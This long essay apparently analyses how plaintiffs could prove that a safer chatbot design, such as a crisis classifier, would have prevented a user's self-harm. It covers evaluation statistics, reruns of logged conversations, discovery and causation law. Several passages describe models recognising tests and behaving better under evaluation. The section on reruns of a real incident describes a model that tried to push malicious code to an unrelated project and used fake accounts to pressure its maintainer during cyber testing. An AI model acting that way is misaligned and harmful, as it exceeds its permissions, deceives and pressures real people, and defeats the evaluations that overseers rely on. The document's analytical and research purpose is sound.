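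Simulated users may also write differently from real ones. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tried to narrow this gap in a set of more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns to imitate. Transluce found newer models far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, whereas Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions stopped recommending help sooner. Whether a newer model counts as a safer design can therefore depend on the test.

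Real conversations would be better evidence, but developers control them. *Beyond Simulations* describes an audit of more than 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and Ash's maker took part in the audit. A plaintiff would need discovery to get similar records.

A chatbot may also do well because its training data included the test questions. Once researchers publish their questions, any later model may have been trained on them. The problem is worst when the alternative is a later model, because its training data may include questions that the original's did not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its questions hidden, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An expert can mostly avoid the problem by writing new scenarios.

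### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this ability inside six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

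If the original chatbot behaves better in tests than in real use, the expert will underestimate how often it fails in real use, which hurts the plaintiff. This problem affects the crisis classifier less because the classifier only scores text. It affects a different training method more, since the training might teach a model to behave well mainly when a conversation looks like a test.

### How much a 15-point difference proves

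Suppose the user's expert in the example case runs 100 test conversations on each design. The original replies harmfully 20 times and the alternative 5 times, a difference of 15 percentage points. If all 100 conversations use different scenarios, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.046

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 6 to 24 points. If the expert repeated the test many times with new scenarios, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

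Suppose the expert wrote only ten scenarios and ran each one ten times. Replies to the same scenario tend to be alike. In the extreme case, all 20 harmful replies might come from two scenarios in which the chatbot failed every time. The expert would then have found only two situations in which it fails, and another set of ten could easily contain none or four.

The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs of each scenario, n replies contain as much information as

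n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent replies. If ρ is 0.5, the expert's 100 replies are worth 100 / 5.5, or about 18. The standard error grows by the square root of 5.5, and the interval widens to about −6 to 36 points. Because that range includes zero, the test no longer rules out, at the usual scientific standard, that the alternative is no better.

More runs of the same scenarios barely help, as these intervals for the same 15-point difference show:

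| Tests on each design | What the expert claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | Safer in this kind of conversation | 6 to 24 points |
| Ten scenarios, ten runs each | Safer in this kind of conversation | −6 to 36 points |
| Ten scenarios, 1,000 runs each | Safer in this kind of conversation | −5 to 35 points |
| 100 scenarios, ten runs each | Safer in this kind of conversation | 8 to 22 points |
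| Ten scenarios, ten runs each | Safer in these ten scenarios | 9 to 21 points |

The last row is narrow because it covers only the ten scenarios tested. NIST's report AI 800-3 similarly separates a model's accuracy on the test's own questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider pool of questions they represent. A plaintiff usually needs a claim about the wider pool, because the conversation that caused the injury was not one of the ten scenarios.

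All these intervals are calculated as if the expert had tested the two designs on separate samples. If the expert tests both designs on the same scenarios, comparing the results scenario by scenario will usually give a narrower interval, but any interval based on only ten scenarios is rough.

The same formula applies to panels of graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten language model graders shared so many errors that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies provided only as much as 1.4 independent graders. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the researchers counted every vote as independent, but not when they accounted for the shared errors.

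A civil claim can succeed even if the interval includes zero, because the user only has to show that it is more likely than not that the alternative was safer. For someone who starts with no view either way, the ten-scenario result makes it roughly 90% likely that the alternative was safer. But a judge could exclude an expert's opinion if the expert ignored the repeated scenarios and reported the narrower interval, since that would be a mistake in method.

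This also complicates the known error rate, one of the *Daubert* factors. The classifier misses some dangerous messages and flags some harmless ones, the grader mislabels some replies, and the interval reflects the error from testing only a sample of conversations. An expert could report any of these as the error rate, but none of them is the chance that the expert is wrong about real users, which also depends on how closely the test resembles real use. The grader for *SAFE-Teen* matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings. A judge who took that figure as a measure of the whole study's error would be misled, because most of those ratings only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all.

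### Five chatbots and thirty questions

McBain and colleagues published a widely reported comparison of chatbots in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), they sent 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. The chatbots handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well but were inconsistent on those in between.

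In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues, including McBain, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They sent each question 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the API, which other companies use to build products on a model. A small OpenAI model labelled each of the 30,000 replies as direct or not, and its labels matched those of human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

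The chatbots answered 77.4% of questions directly through the API and 62.2% on the websites. For questions rated very high risk, such as how to make sure a suicide attempt succeeds, the gap was wider, with rates of 24.8% and 4.6%. Claude answered one question about firearm injuries directly in all 100 runs through the API and in none on its website. Gemini was an exception and gave slightly more direct answers on its website overall.

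This would be useful evidence against a company that built a companion app on one of these APIs without adding any safeguards. The company could hardly argue that nothing more was possible when the model's developer had a more cautious version on its website. But the study can't show whether a classifier, hidden instructions or something else on the website made the difference, so a plaintiff who proposes a particular guardrail would still have to test it.

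A direct answer is not always harmful. One question asks for advice about the writer's own suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer might give a helpline number. Grok answered this question directly every time through the API but never on its website. The website looks more cautious on the study's measure, but it may have been less helpful to someone in danger.

Repeated runs add little information because in about three-quarters of the 300 combinations of question, chatbot and access route, the chatbot gave a direct answer either all 100 times or never. The very high risk category contains 6,000 replies but only six questions. Cantor and colleagues partly accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline. They estimated the gap for very high risk questions at 16 points, with an interval of 10 to 22. The gap plainly varied between questions, but the model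 does not allow for that, so the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new questions.

The study would hardly help the user in the example case, who asked no question and had been talking for three hours. *SAFE-Teen* would help more, because it covers long conversations and indirect signs of danger. But its main result is an average across 18 chatbots, while a plaintiff usually sues over one. With the added prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures on acute danger fell from 110 of 195 ratings to 72 of 207. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they fell only from 35 of 228 to 29 of 229, which could easily be chance. An expert therefore cannot assume that a guardrail effective on average would have worked on the defendant's product.

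### What the official guidance covers

A judge looking for an accepted standard for these tests will not find much. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

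AI 800-3 is more useful on statistics. NIST used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how generalized linear mixed models can measure uncertainty more precisely than common methods. These statistical models can separate variation between questions from variation between runs. Cantor and colleagues used a model of this type. An expert who follows AI 800-3 can at least point to a federal agency that recommends the method.

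NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a guide to good practice. The guide leaves out tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, the two subjects a court would most need help with.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains statements the defence could quote. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, it also warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour.

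### Too immature for court, or no worse than other evidence?

A developer could argue that a jury should not hear evaluation results at all. Psychiatrists cannot agree on what a good reply looks like, and the agencies that write the guidance say the methods are still new. Results may also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that one API's behaviour completely reversed between two tests two months apart. OpenAI's standard tests also missed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

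The plaintiff can reasonably answer that courts already admit expert evidence with similar weaknesses. Jafari and colleagues note that when researchers tested the current US manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, yet psychiatrists still testify about diagnoses. Engineers have testified about alternative designs they never built, as McMeeking did in the vein filter litigation. An evaluation is also unusually easy to challenge, because the other side can run the same conversations with its own grader and show the jury a different result.

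Developers also rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and they publish the results as evidence of safety. If a plaintiff's expert tests a classifier as carefully as the developer tests its own models, which is the kind of rigour *Kumho Tire* requires, the developer can challenge that test but would struggle to argue that evaluations in general are unreliable.

The plaintiff's argument seems much stronger for a claim about a chatbot's replies than for a claim about injuries. An expert with enough scenarios, a grader whose accuracy has been checked and a realistic margin of error should be able to tell a jury that one design gives harmful replies less often than another in a certain kind of conversation. Crash tests also use a stand-in for a person, but engineers have spent decades comparing dummy readings with the injuries people suffer in real crashes. No comparable research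 appears to link a chatbot's test scores to the number of users who come to harm.

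## Rerunning the event with the alternative design

Evaluations measure how often a design fails across many conversations, but a jury has to decide about the one conversation that came before the injury. The most direct proof is a rerun, in which an expert feeds the recorded conversation to the original system and to the alternative, many times each, and compares what they do. The equivalent for a car would be to repeat the crash at the same speed and angle with a stronger door.

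In the example case, the expert would first give the rebuilt original chatbot the log up to the message about everyone being better off without the user, and check whether it produces replies like the recorded one. If it nearly always behaves well, the rebuilding has probably gone wrong, and a good result from the alternative would prove little.

### What the expert needs

| Item | Why it matters |
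|---|---|
| The complete log, with times and any edited or deleted messages | Each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation |
| The exact model version | Developers change models without changing the product's name |
| The system instructions | One hidden sentence about self-harm could change the reply |
| Stored memory | The chatbot may have used notes from conversations that are not in the log |
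| Settings for randomness and length | They affect how much replies vary and how much of the conversation the model can read |
| Routing software, classifiers and their thresholds | Another model may have answered some of the messages |

The last item is easy to overlook. Cantor and colleagues found a gap between APIs and websites, so an expert who reruns a website conversation through the API may be testing quite a different system.

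### Getting the records and the model

Users can often download their own chats, but most of the other items are on the developer's computers. The user's lawyers would first ask the developer in writing to preserve everything in the table. A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and the lawyers can ask the court for a preservation order if they doubt the developer will do so.

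Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a company fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence and the lost evidence can't be replaced. The judge can then order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case, but can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A developer can retire a model without deleting its parameters. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

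Judges have been fairly willing to order developers to hand over logs. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Within days of her suit, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to send her lawyers the man's chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026, despite OpenAI's objections about users' privacy. An expert could run a classifier on a sample of chats like that one and count its false alarms.

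None of these orders required OpenAI to produce or run an old model. A developer would resist such an order much more strongly, because anyone with a copy of the parameters could use the model for free or remove its safeguards. Courts usually address such worries with a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. Lawyers in software cases often inspect source code on a locked-down computer under such an order. An expert could similarly test a model on the developer's machines, or the developer could run tests the expert specifies while both sides watch.

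Such access is feasible. After separate incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed, initially for eight weeks, to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, transcripts of the incidents and permission to hear confidential information from employees. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but an injured user would need a court order or, in Europe, would have to rely on the disclosure duties covered in a later section.

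### Replies that change from run to run

Because a chatbot's replies vary, a single rerun proves very little. Suppose the proposed alternative is a different training method, and the expert runs the conversation 200 times on each model. The original answers the crucial message harmfully in 120 runs (60%) and the alternative in 10 (5%). These rates are a poor guide to what would happen with other users, because all the runs continue the same conversation, but that conversation is the one at issue in the case.

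If the original had failed in only 4 of its 200 runs, the developer would argue that the recorded reply was a fluke. That argument would be weak on causation, since the log proves that the reply happened, but stronger on whether the design was reasonable, because the rarer the failure, the less expected harm a safer design would remove.

The crisis classifier needs far fewer runs because it gives the same text the same or nearly the same score each time. The expert can run it over the recorded messages and see which ones pass the threshold.

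Engineers can reduce the variation in a chatbot's replies by making the software always choose the most probable token, but some variation usually remains. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of each batch can change the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply may differ too.

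Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same request 1,000 times to an open-weight model, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly.

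Repeatability mainly helps the other side check the expert's work. A 60% rate is still only a probability, even if every run can be repeated exactly. The expert should use the chatbot's original settings, because a model that replies harmfully in 40% of ordinary runs might never do so when the software always picks the most probable token, which the user's chatbot did not do. The expert should also record the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, for every run.

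An expert with access to the original model can also check the rebuilt system against the log. The expert can use the token probabilities to calculate how likely the rebuilt system was to give the recorded reply, then do the same for new replies of similar length. If the recorded reply is far less probable than any of the new ones, the expert probably has the wrong model version, instructions or memory.

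### When the conversation takes another course

Suppose the user in the example case sent 90 messages and the crucial one was the 84th. If the alternative design replies differently to the 20th message, the user's recorded 21st message responds to something the alternative never wrote. An expert can handle this in three ways, and the best choice depends on the alternative.

**Testing each turn separately.** The expert gives the alternative model the recorded conversation up to each of the 90 messages and collects only its next reply, so every user message in the test is one the user actually sent. But the alternative has to continue a conversation that the original model shaped. By the 84th message, the original's tone had been drifting towards the user's for hours. With a model trained to flatter people less, the conversation might never have reached that point, so this test could understate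 the benefit of that training.

**Stopping at the first difference.** This method suits the crisis classifier very well because the classifier doesn't change the chatbot's replies until a message passes the threshold. Until then, the recorded conversation can be treated as the one the user would have had with the classifier in place. The rerun ends at that message, and other witnesses address what the user would have done next.

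The first flag may not come where the plaintiff wants it, though. If the 61st message passes the threshold, the fixed response would have appeared much earlier, and the user might never have written the 84th. That could favor the plaintiff, since help would have come sooner. It could also favor the developer if the 61st message was only a bitter joke about the lost job and the response might have driven the user away. The expert has to report the first flag in either case.

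If the alternative design is a different training method, stopping at the first difference is nearly useless, because the new model will word its first reply differently. The expert could instead stop at the first difference in substance, but would have to justify which differences count as substantive.

**Simulating the user.** The expert has another language model play the user for the whole conversation. Only this method can show how a retrained chatbot behaves over a three-hour conversation shaped by its own earlier replies. But the developer will point out that nobody knows how the real user would have replied. The expert could test the simulated user by having it talk to the original chatbot and comparing its messages with the real ones in the log. Even a good match would show only that the simulated user resembles the real one when the chatbot behaves badly.

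For a training claim, testing each turn separately is probably the safest main method, with simulated conversations as supporting evidence.

### Reruns of a real incident

The most detailed public reruns of an AI incident concern a cyberattack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked several models to break into simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

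In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI and Anthropic then separately reran the event, each using the original model and the record of its actions.

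*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's reruns. During a long task, the testing software replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with the outside world simulated, so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

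Anthropic replayed the record from different points in the attack, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports its figures. These are the main results for Mythos 5:

| Who ran it, and from where | Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, just before the code was submitted | 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
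| AISI, same point | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic, early points | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, early points | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

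The reruns suggest that Mythos 5 would not have stopped even if it had known its target was a real person, though an experienced engineer might well have testified that it would. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its rate of attack stayed the same. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), the researchers asked these questions separately from the runs in which the model carried on with the task. An expert therefore cannot find out what an alternative design would have done by describing the situation to it and asking.

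The starting point mattered a great deal. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum" once an attack is under way. Anthropic's early and late edits differed in kind as well as in timing, so its figures do not isolate the effect of timing, but AISI's late reruns fit the same pattern. In a lawsuit, each side would be tempted to choose the starting point that suits it, so a judge should want to see results from several.

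AISI also gave the Mythos 5 record to other models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 both frequently continued the attack, even in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Yet when Järviniemi and colleagues started models on 100 invented scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. The reruns also counted preparations for an attack, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model behaves differently when it takes over another model's half-finished attack. Testing each turn of a chatbot's log separately could be unfair to an alternative design in the same way.

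Newer models can also look safer in a rerun than they are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, but AISI could not rule out that they had recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) in only 2% of the invented scenarios, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the reruns because that model so often suspected a simulation. A plaintiff who offers a later model as the safer design should expect the objection that it may have behaved better because it recognised a test.

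The defence could find other weaknesses. AISI removed words such as "persona" from the summary before adding any clarifications, because they wrongly implied that real people were simulated. That makes sense for research, but even the runs with no clarifications therefore did not start from the exact record. Anthropic warned that its replays might not match the original environment and that it could not check all its automated scoring by hand.

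One of Anthropic's findings is similar to the crisis classifier example. Bot Mutiny reports the company's claim that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. A rerun that stops at the first difference can produce this kind of result. But a flag alone does not prevent anything, so a plaintiff would also have to show what the system does after raising one.

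### When the original model is missing

A developer may have deleted the original model, or a judge may refuse to order the developer to run it. Neither would weaken a claim about the crisis classifier much. The log shows what the original model wrote, and an expert can use the classifier to score the user's messages without that model. The expert only loses the ability to measure how often the original failed, which matters more to whether the design was reasonable than to whether the classifier would have intervened.

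The loss is much more serious for a claim about training, because the expert then has to use a substitute, such as a later model from the same developer or an open-weight model. This is risky because even models from the same developer can behave very differently on the same record. Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's early replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

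The expert should therefore run the substitute on the log before changing anything. If it handles the crucial message well every time, the expert cannot use it to show that different training would have fixed the failure. A substitute that fails at about the same points as the original, and behaves well where the original did, can support the claim that the training method reduces this kind of failure in similar models.

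Results from a substitute model don't show that the developer's own model, retrained in this way, would have answered this user differently, and *Joiner* lets a judge exclude an expert's opinion that it would have. To support that opinion, the plaintiff would need evidence about the original model, such as the developer's internal experiments. If the developer lost the original after its duty to preserve it began, the plaintiff could ask the judge under Rule 37(e) to bar the developer from objecting that the substitute is a different model.

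### When a jury may see the rerun

American courts let a party recreate an event for the jury only if the conditions were substantially similar to the original ones. The conditions don't have to be identical, and minor differences affect only how much weight the jury gives the recreation. In *Gladhill v. General Motors* (1984), a case about a car's brakes, the accident happened at night on a steep, curving road. The trial judge let the jury see a film of an experienced driver braking in daylight on a flat, straight road, and a federal appeals court held that the judge should not have allowed it.

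Courts apply a looser standard to a test that only illustrates a scientific principle. The test does not have to match the event, but it must not look like a re-creation. In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), General Motors wanted to show films of a car on a test track with part of its steering disconnected. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the films, because jurors might take the staged drive for what had happened in the accident.

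For a chatbot, the conditions are the items in the table at the start of this section. A rerun on a newer server would probably still be substantially similar, but a rerun without the chatbot's stored memory might not be if that memory contained notes about the user's depression. The best evidence of similarity is that the rebuilt original system fails the same way it did in the real event. Mythos 5 repeated its original failure in 83% of Anthropic's unedited early replays.

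An experiment on an open-weight model can at most illustrate a principle, for example that rewarding agreement makes a model more likely to endorse a user's despair. The expert should present the results as a chart of rates. If jurors instead saw the user's own messages in a familiar chat window, followed by a kind and sensible reply from a model the developer never made, they could easily believe they were seeing what would have happened. Conversations with a simulated user could mislead jurors in the same way, so a judge who admits them should probably require the expert to present them as illustrations too.

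## Whether the alternative would have prevented this person's harm

A rerun can show that the crisis classifier would have flagged the message in the example case. The developer can accept this and still deny that the classifier's absence caused the injury, because the user might have read the fixed response, closed the chatbot and attempted suicide anyway.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022) traces the difficulty of proving causation to features of the AI system, such as its opacity and unpredictability. Its case studies are cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. If an expert can prove that a better sensor would have stopped a drone before it hit a pedestrian, little remains to prove about causation. In most chatbot cases, the harm also depends on a person's own decision, so even a perfect account of the software would leave much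 doubt about whether a different design would have prevented it.

It is easy to merge three claims about an alternative design:

- it changes the chatbot's replies;
- it lowers the number of injuries across all users;
- it would have prevented this user's injury.

Suppose a classifier cuts harmful replies from 20% to 5%, and suicide attempts from 4 to 3 per 10,000 users. A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that it removes 75% of harmful replies, but it prevents only 25% of suicide attempts, presumably because most users who attempt suicide would do so whatever the chatbot wrote. The user in the lawsuit might or might not be one of those whose attempts it would have prevented.

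A plaintiff has to prove both general causation, meaning that something can cause a type of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the plaintiff's injury. Epidemiology mostly addresses general causation. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), epidemiology evaluates whether exposing a population to something is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs.

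### The but-for test in California

California courts ask whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), jurors ask whether a reasonable person would say that the defect helped to bring about the harm. A trivial or remote contribution is not enough, but the defect can be one cause among several. A factor is not substantial if the same harm would have occurred without it, so this test is usually as hard to meet as but-for causation.

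The exception is for independent causes that operate at the same time, each of which would have been enough alone. If two arsonists' fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed, both arsonists are liable. This exception will seldom help a chatbot user, because a long depression and a harmful reply normally combine to cause the injury. The user then has to show that the depression would not have led to the same injury without the reply.

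In *Soule*, the case about the car's floor and the driver's feet, General Motors had evidence that the collision would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the design of the car. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have told jurors explicitly that a defect is not a substantial factor in causing injuries if the crash would have caused identical injuries without it.

The court compares what happened with what would have happened under the alternative design, not with what would have happened without the product. A missing seat belt can cause a head injury even if it didn't cause the crash. Similarly, the user in the example case has to prove only that the attempt would probably not have happened with the classifier in place, not that the chatbot created the suicidal feelings.

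### Why courts ask whether the risk doubled

Let P₀ be the risk of injury under the original design and P₁ the risk under the alternative, as in the risk-utility comparison earlier. The probability of causation is the chance that an injury which did happen would not have happened under the alternative:

probability of causation = 1 − P₁ / P₀

With 4 and 3 injuries per 10,000 users, the formula gives 1 − 3/4, or 25%. The plaintiff has to show more than 50%, so the claim fails on these figures alone. The result exceeds 50% only if P₀ is more than twice P₁, which means the missing guardrail would have had to cut injuries by more than half.

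Courts arrived at the same rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the plaintiffs were two children with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. These limb defects occur in about one birth in 1,000 without the drug, so Judge Kozinski (1995) reasoned that under California law the plaintiffs had to show a rate of more than two per 1,000 among mothers who took it. None of their statistical experts estimated a rate that high, so the court excluded their testimony and the company won. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar requirement in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case.

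Kozinski acknowledged that the rule would produce unjust results. If a drug raises the risk of an injury by half, it causes a third of the injuries among the people who take it, yet none of the injured people can recover damages. But if they all could, the company would pay two people the drug had not harmed for every one it had. Kozinski thought some unfairness was inevitable when courts have only probabilities to go on, and he left the choice of rule to the states.

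The rule is hardest on plaintiffs who have only statistics. Nobody could tell from examining a child whether Bendectin had caused the birth defect. Chatbot cases have a log of the conversation, and often messages to friends, medical records and witnesses who saw the person that day. The California jury instruction quotes rulings that jurors may draw on ordinary experience and that plaintiffs need not rule out every other possibility. But plaintiffs need an expert if the question is too complex for common experience.

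### Why the true figure may be higher or lower

In *Fitting Science into Legal Contexts* (2014), Philip Dawid, David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg argue that scientists mostly study the effects of causes. Courts usually need to know the causes of effects. For example, a scientist might ask whether adding a classifier lowers the number of suicide attempts, while a court would ask whether the lack of one caused this user's attempt. A well-run trial can answer the first question but not the second, because nobody can observe the same person on the same evening with both designs.

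*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), by Dawid and Monica Musio, illustrates the problem with a woman called Juanita, who took 80mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. It is unclear even whether to compare this with taking no Lipitor, taking 40mg, or stopping after two years, and each comparison could give a different answer. The requirement to name an alternative design helps because it fixes which comparison the court should make.

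The formula also assumes that the alternative never causes an injury. Suppose that of 10,000 users, four attempt suicide with the original chatbot and three would do so with the classifier. If the classifier never causes an attempt, those three are all among the original four, so it prevents one of the four attempts and the probability of causation is 25%. But if the fixed response makes one user feel rejected and causes a new attempt, the classifier must prevent two of the original four for the total to be three, so the probability is 50%. If it causes three new attempts and prevents all four original ones, the probability is 100%.

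The injury rates alone are therefore consistent with anything from 25% to 100%. A ratio below two means only that one cannot be sure the probability exceeds 50%, as Dawid, Musio and Fienberg point out in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013). So Kozinski went too far when he wrote that such a ratio "actually tends to disprove legal causation". The plaintiff still loses without other evidence, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

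If a developer argues that crisis responses drive some people to harm themselves, the argument counts against the classifier in the risk-utility balance, but it also helps the plaintiff show that the classifier would have prevented the injury. For a given fall in total injuries, the more people the response harms, the more it must also save, and the more likely it is that the plaintiff would have been among those saved.

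The two groups of users also have to be comparable. Random assignment makes them comparable on average, but when a study compares injuries before and after an update, the two groups may differ. News of a lawsuit might change who talks to the chatbot about suicide, and any resulting change in injuries would then be wrongly attributed to the update.

A claim about a death also has to specify a period because, as Dawid and Musio note, everyone dies eventually. Suppose four users in 10,000 attempt suicide within a year under either design, but the original design brings every attempt forward by six months. The yearly totals would give a probability of causation of zero, even though the design affected all four people. The *Reference Manual* and the American Law Institute have both raised this problem of acceleration. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a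 blog post from the defence side, replies that epidemiologists can calculate risks within narrower time windows. That would work in this example if the date of each attempt were known.

### What the log adds

The 25% figure applies when the court knows nothing else about the injured user. Facts about the person can change it substantially. Kozinski gave the example of a study in which smoking raises a risk by only 50%. A smoker who never drinks might be able to show that, among nondrinkers, smoking more than doubles the risk.

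In the example case, the log shows that the user received a harmful reply, and the rerun shows that the classifier would have replaced it. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) derives limits on the probability of causation in cases like this, where a cause affects an outcome through an observable step.

A simple calculation shows why the extra step matters. Assume that the classifier affects injuries only by changing replies, and that harmful replies reach high-risk and low-risk users equally often. The classifier spares 1,500 users in every 10,000 a harmful reply and prevents one injury. The risk of injury must then be about 6.7 per 10,000 higher after a harmful reply than after a safe one. The totals come out right if the two risks are about 9.3 and 2.7 per 10,000:

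original: 0.20 × 9.3 + 0.80 × 2.7 ≈ 4

alternative: 0.05 × 9.3 + 0.95 × 2.7 ≈ 3

For a user who received a harmful reply that the classifier would have replaced, the probability of causation is 1 − 2.7/9.3, or about 71%. The trial results would support this user's claim, even though they defeat the claim of an injured user chosen at random.

The developer would dispute the assumption that harmful replies reach all users equally often. People in the greatest danger probably write the darkest messages, and a chatbot that mirrors its users may give its worst replies to those messages. Suppose the users whose replies the classifier changes had a risk of 20 per 10,000 without it. Removing 6.7 would then mean a probability of only 33% that the classifier would have prevented a given user's harm. On this reasoning, the probability exceeds 50%, and the claim succeeds, only if their risk without the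 classifier was below about 13 per 10,000. An expert would therefore need to compare users who wrote similar messages but received different replies.

### Illness, ignored warnings and workarounds

Many plaintiffs in these cases were ill before they used a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. An earlier illness does not defeat such a claim. Under a related California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another condition was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

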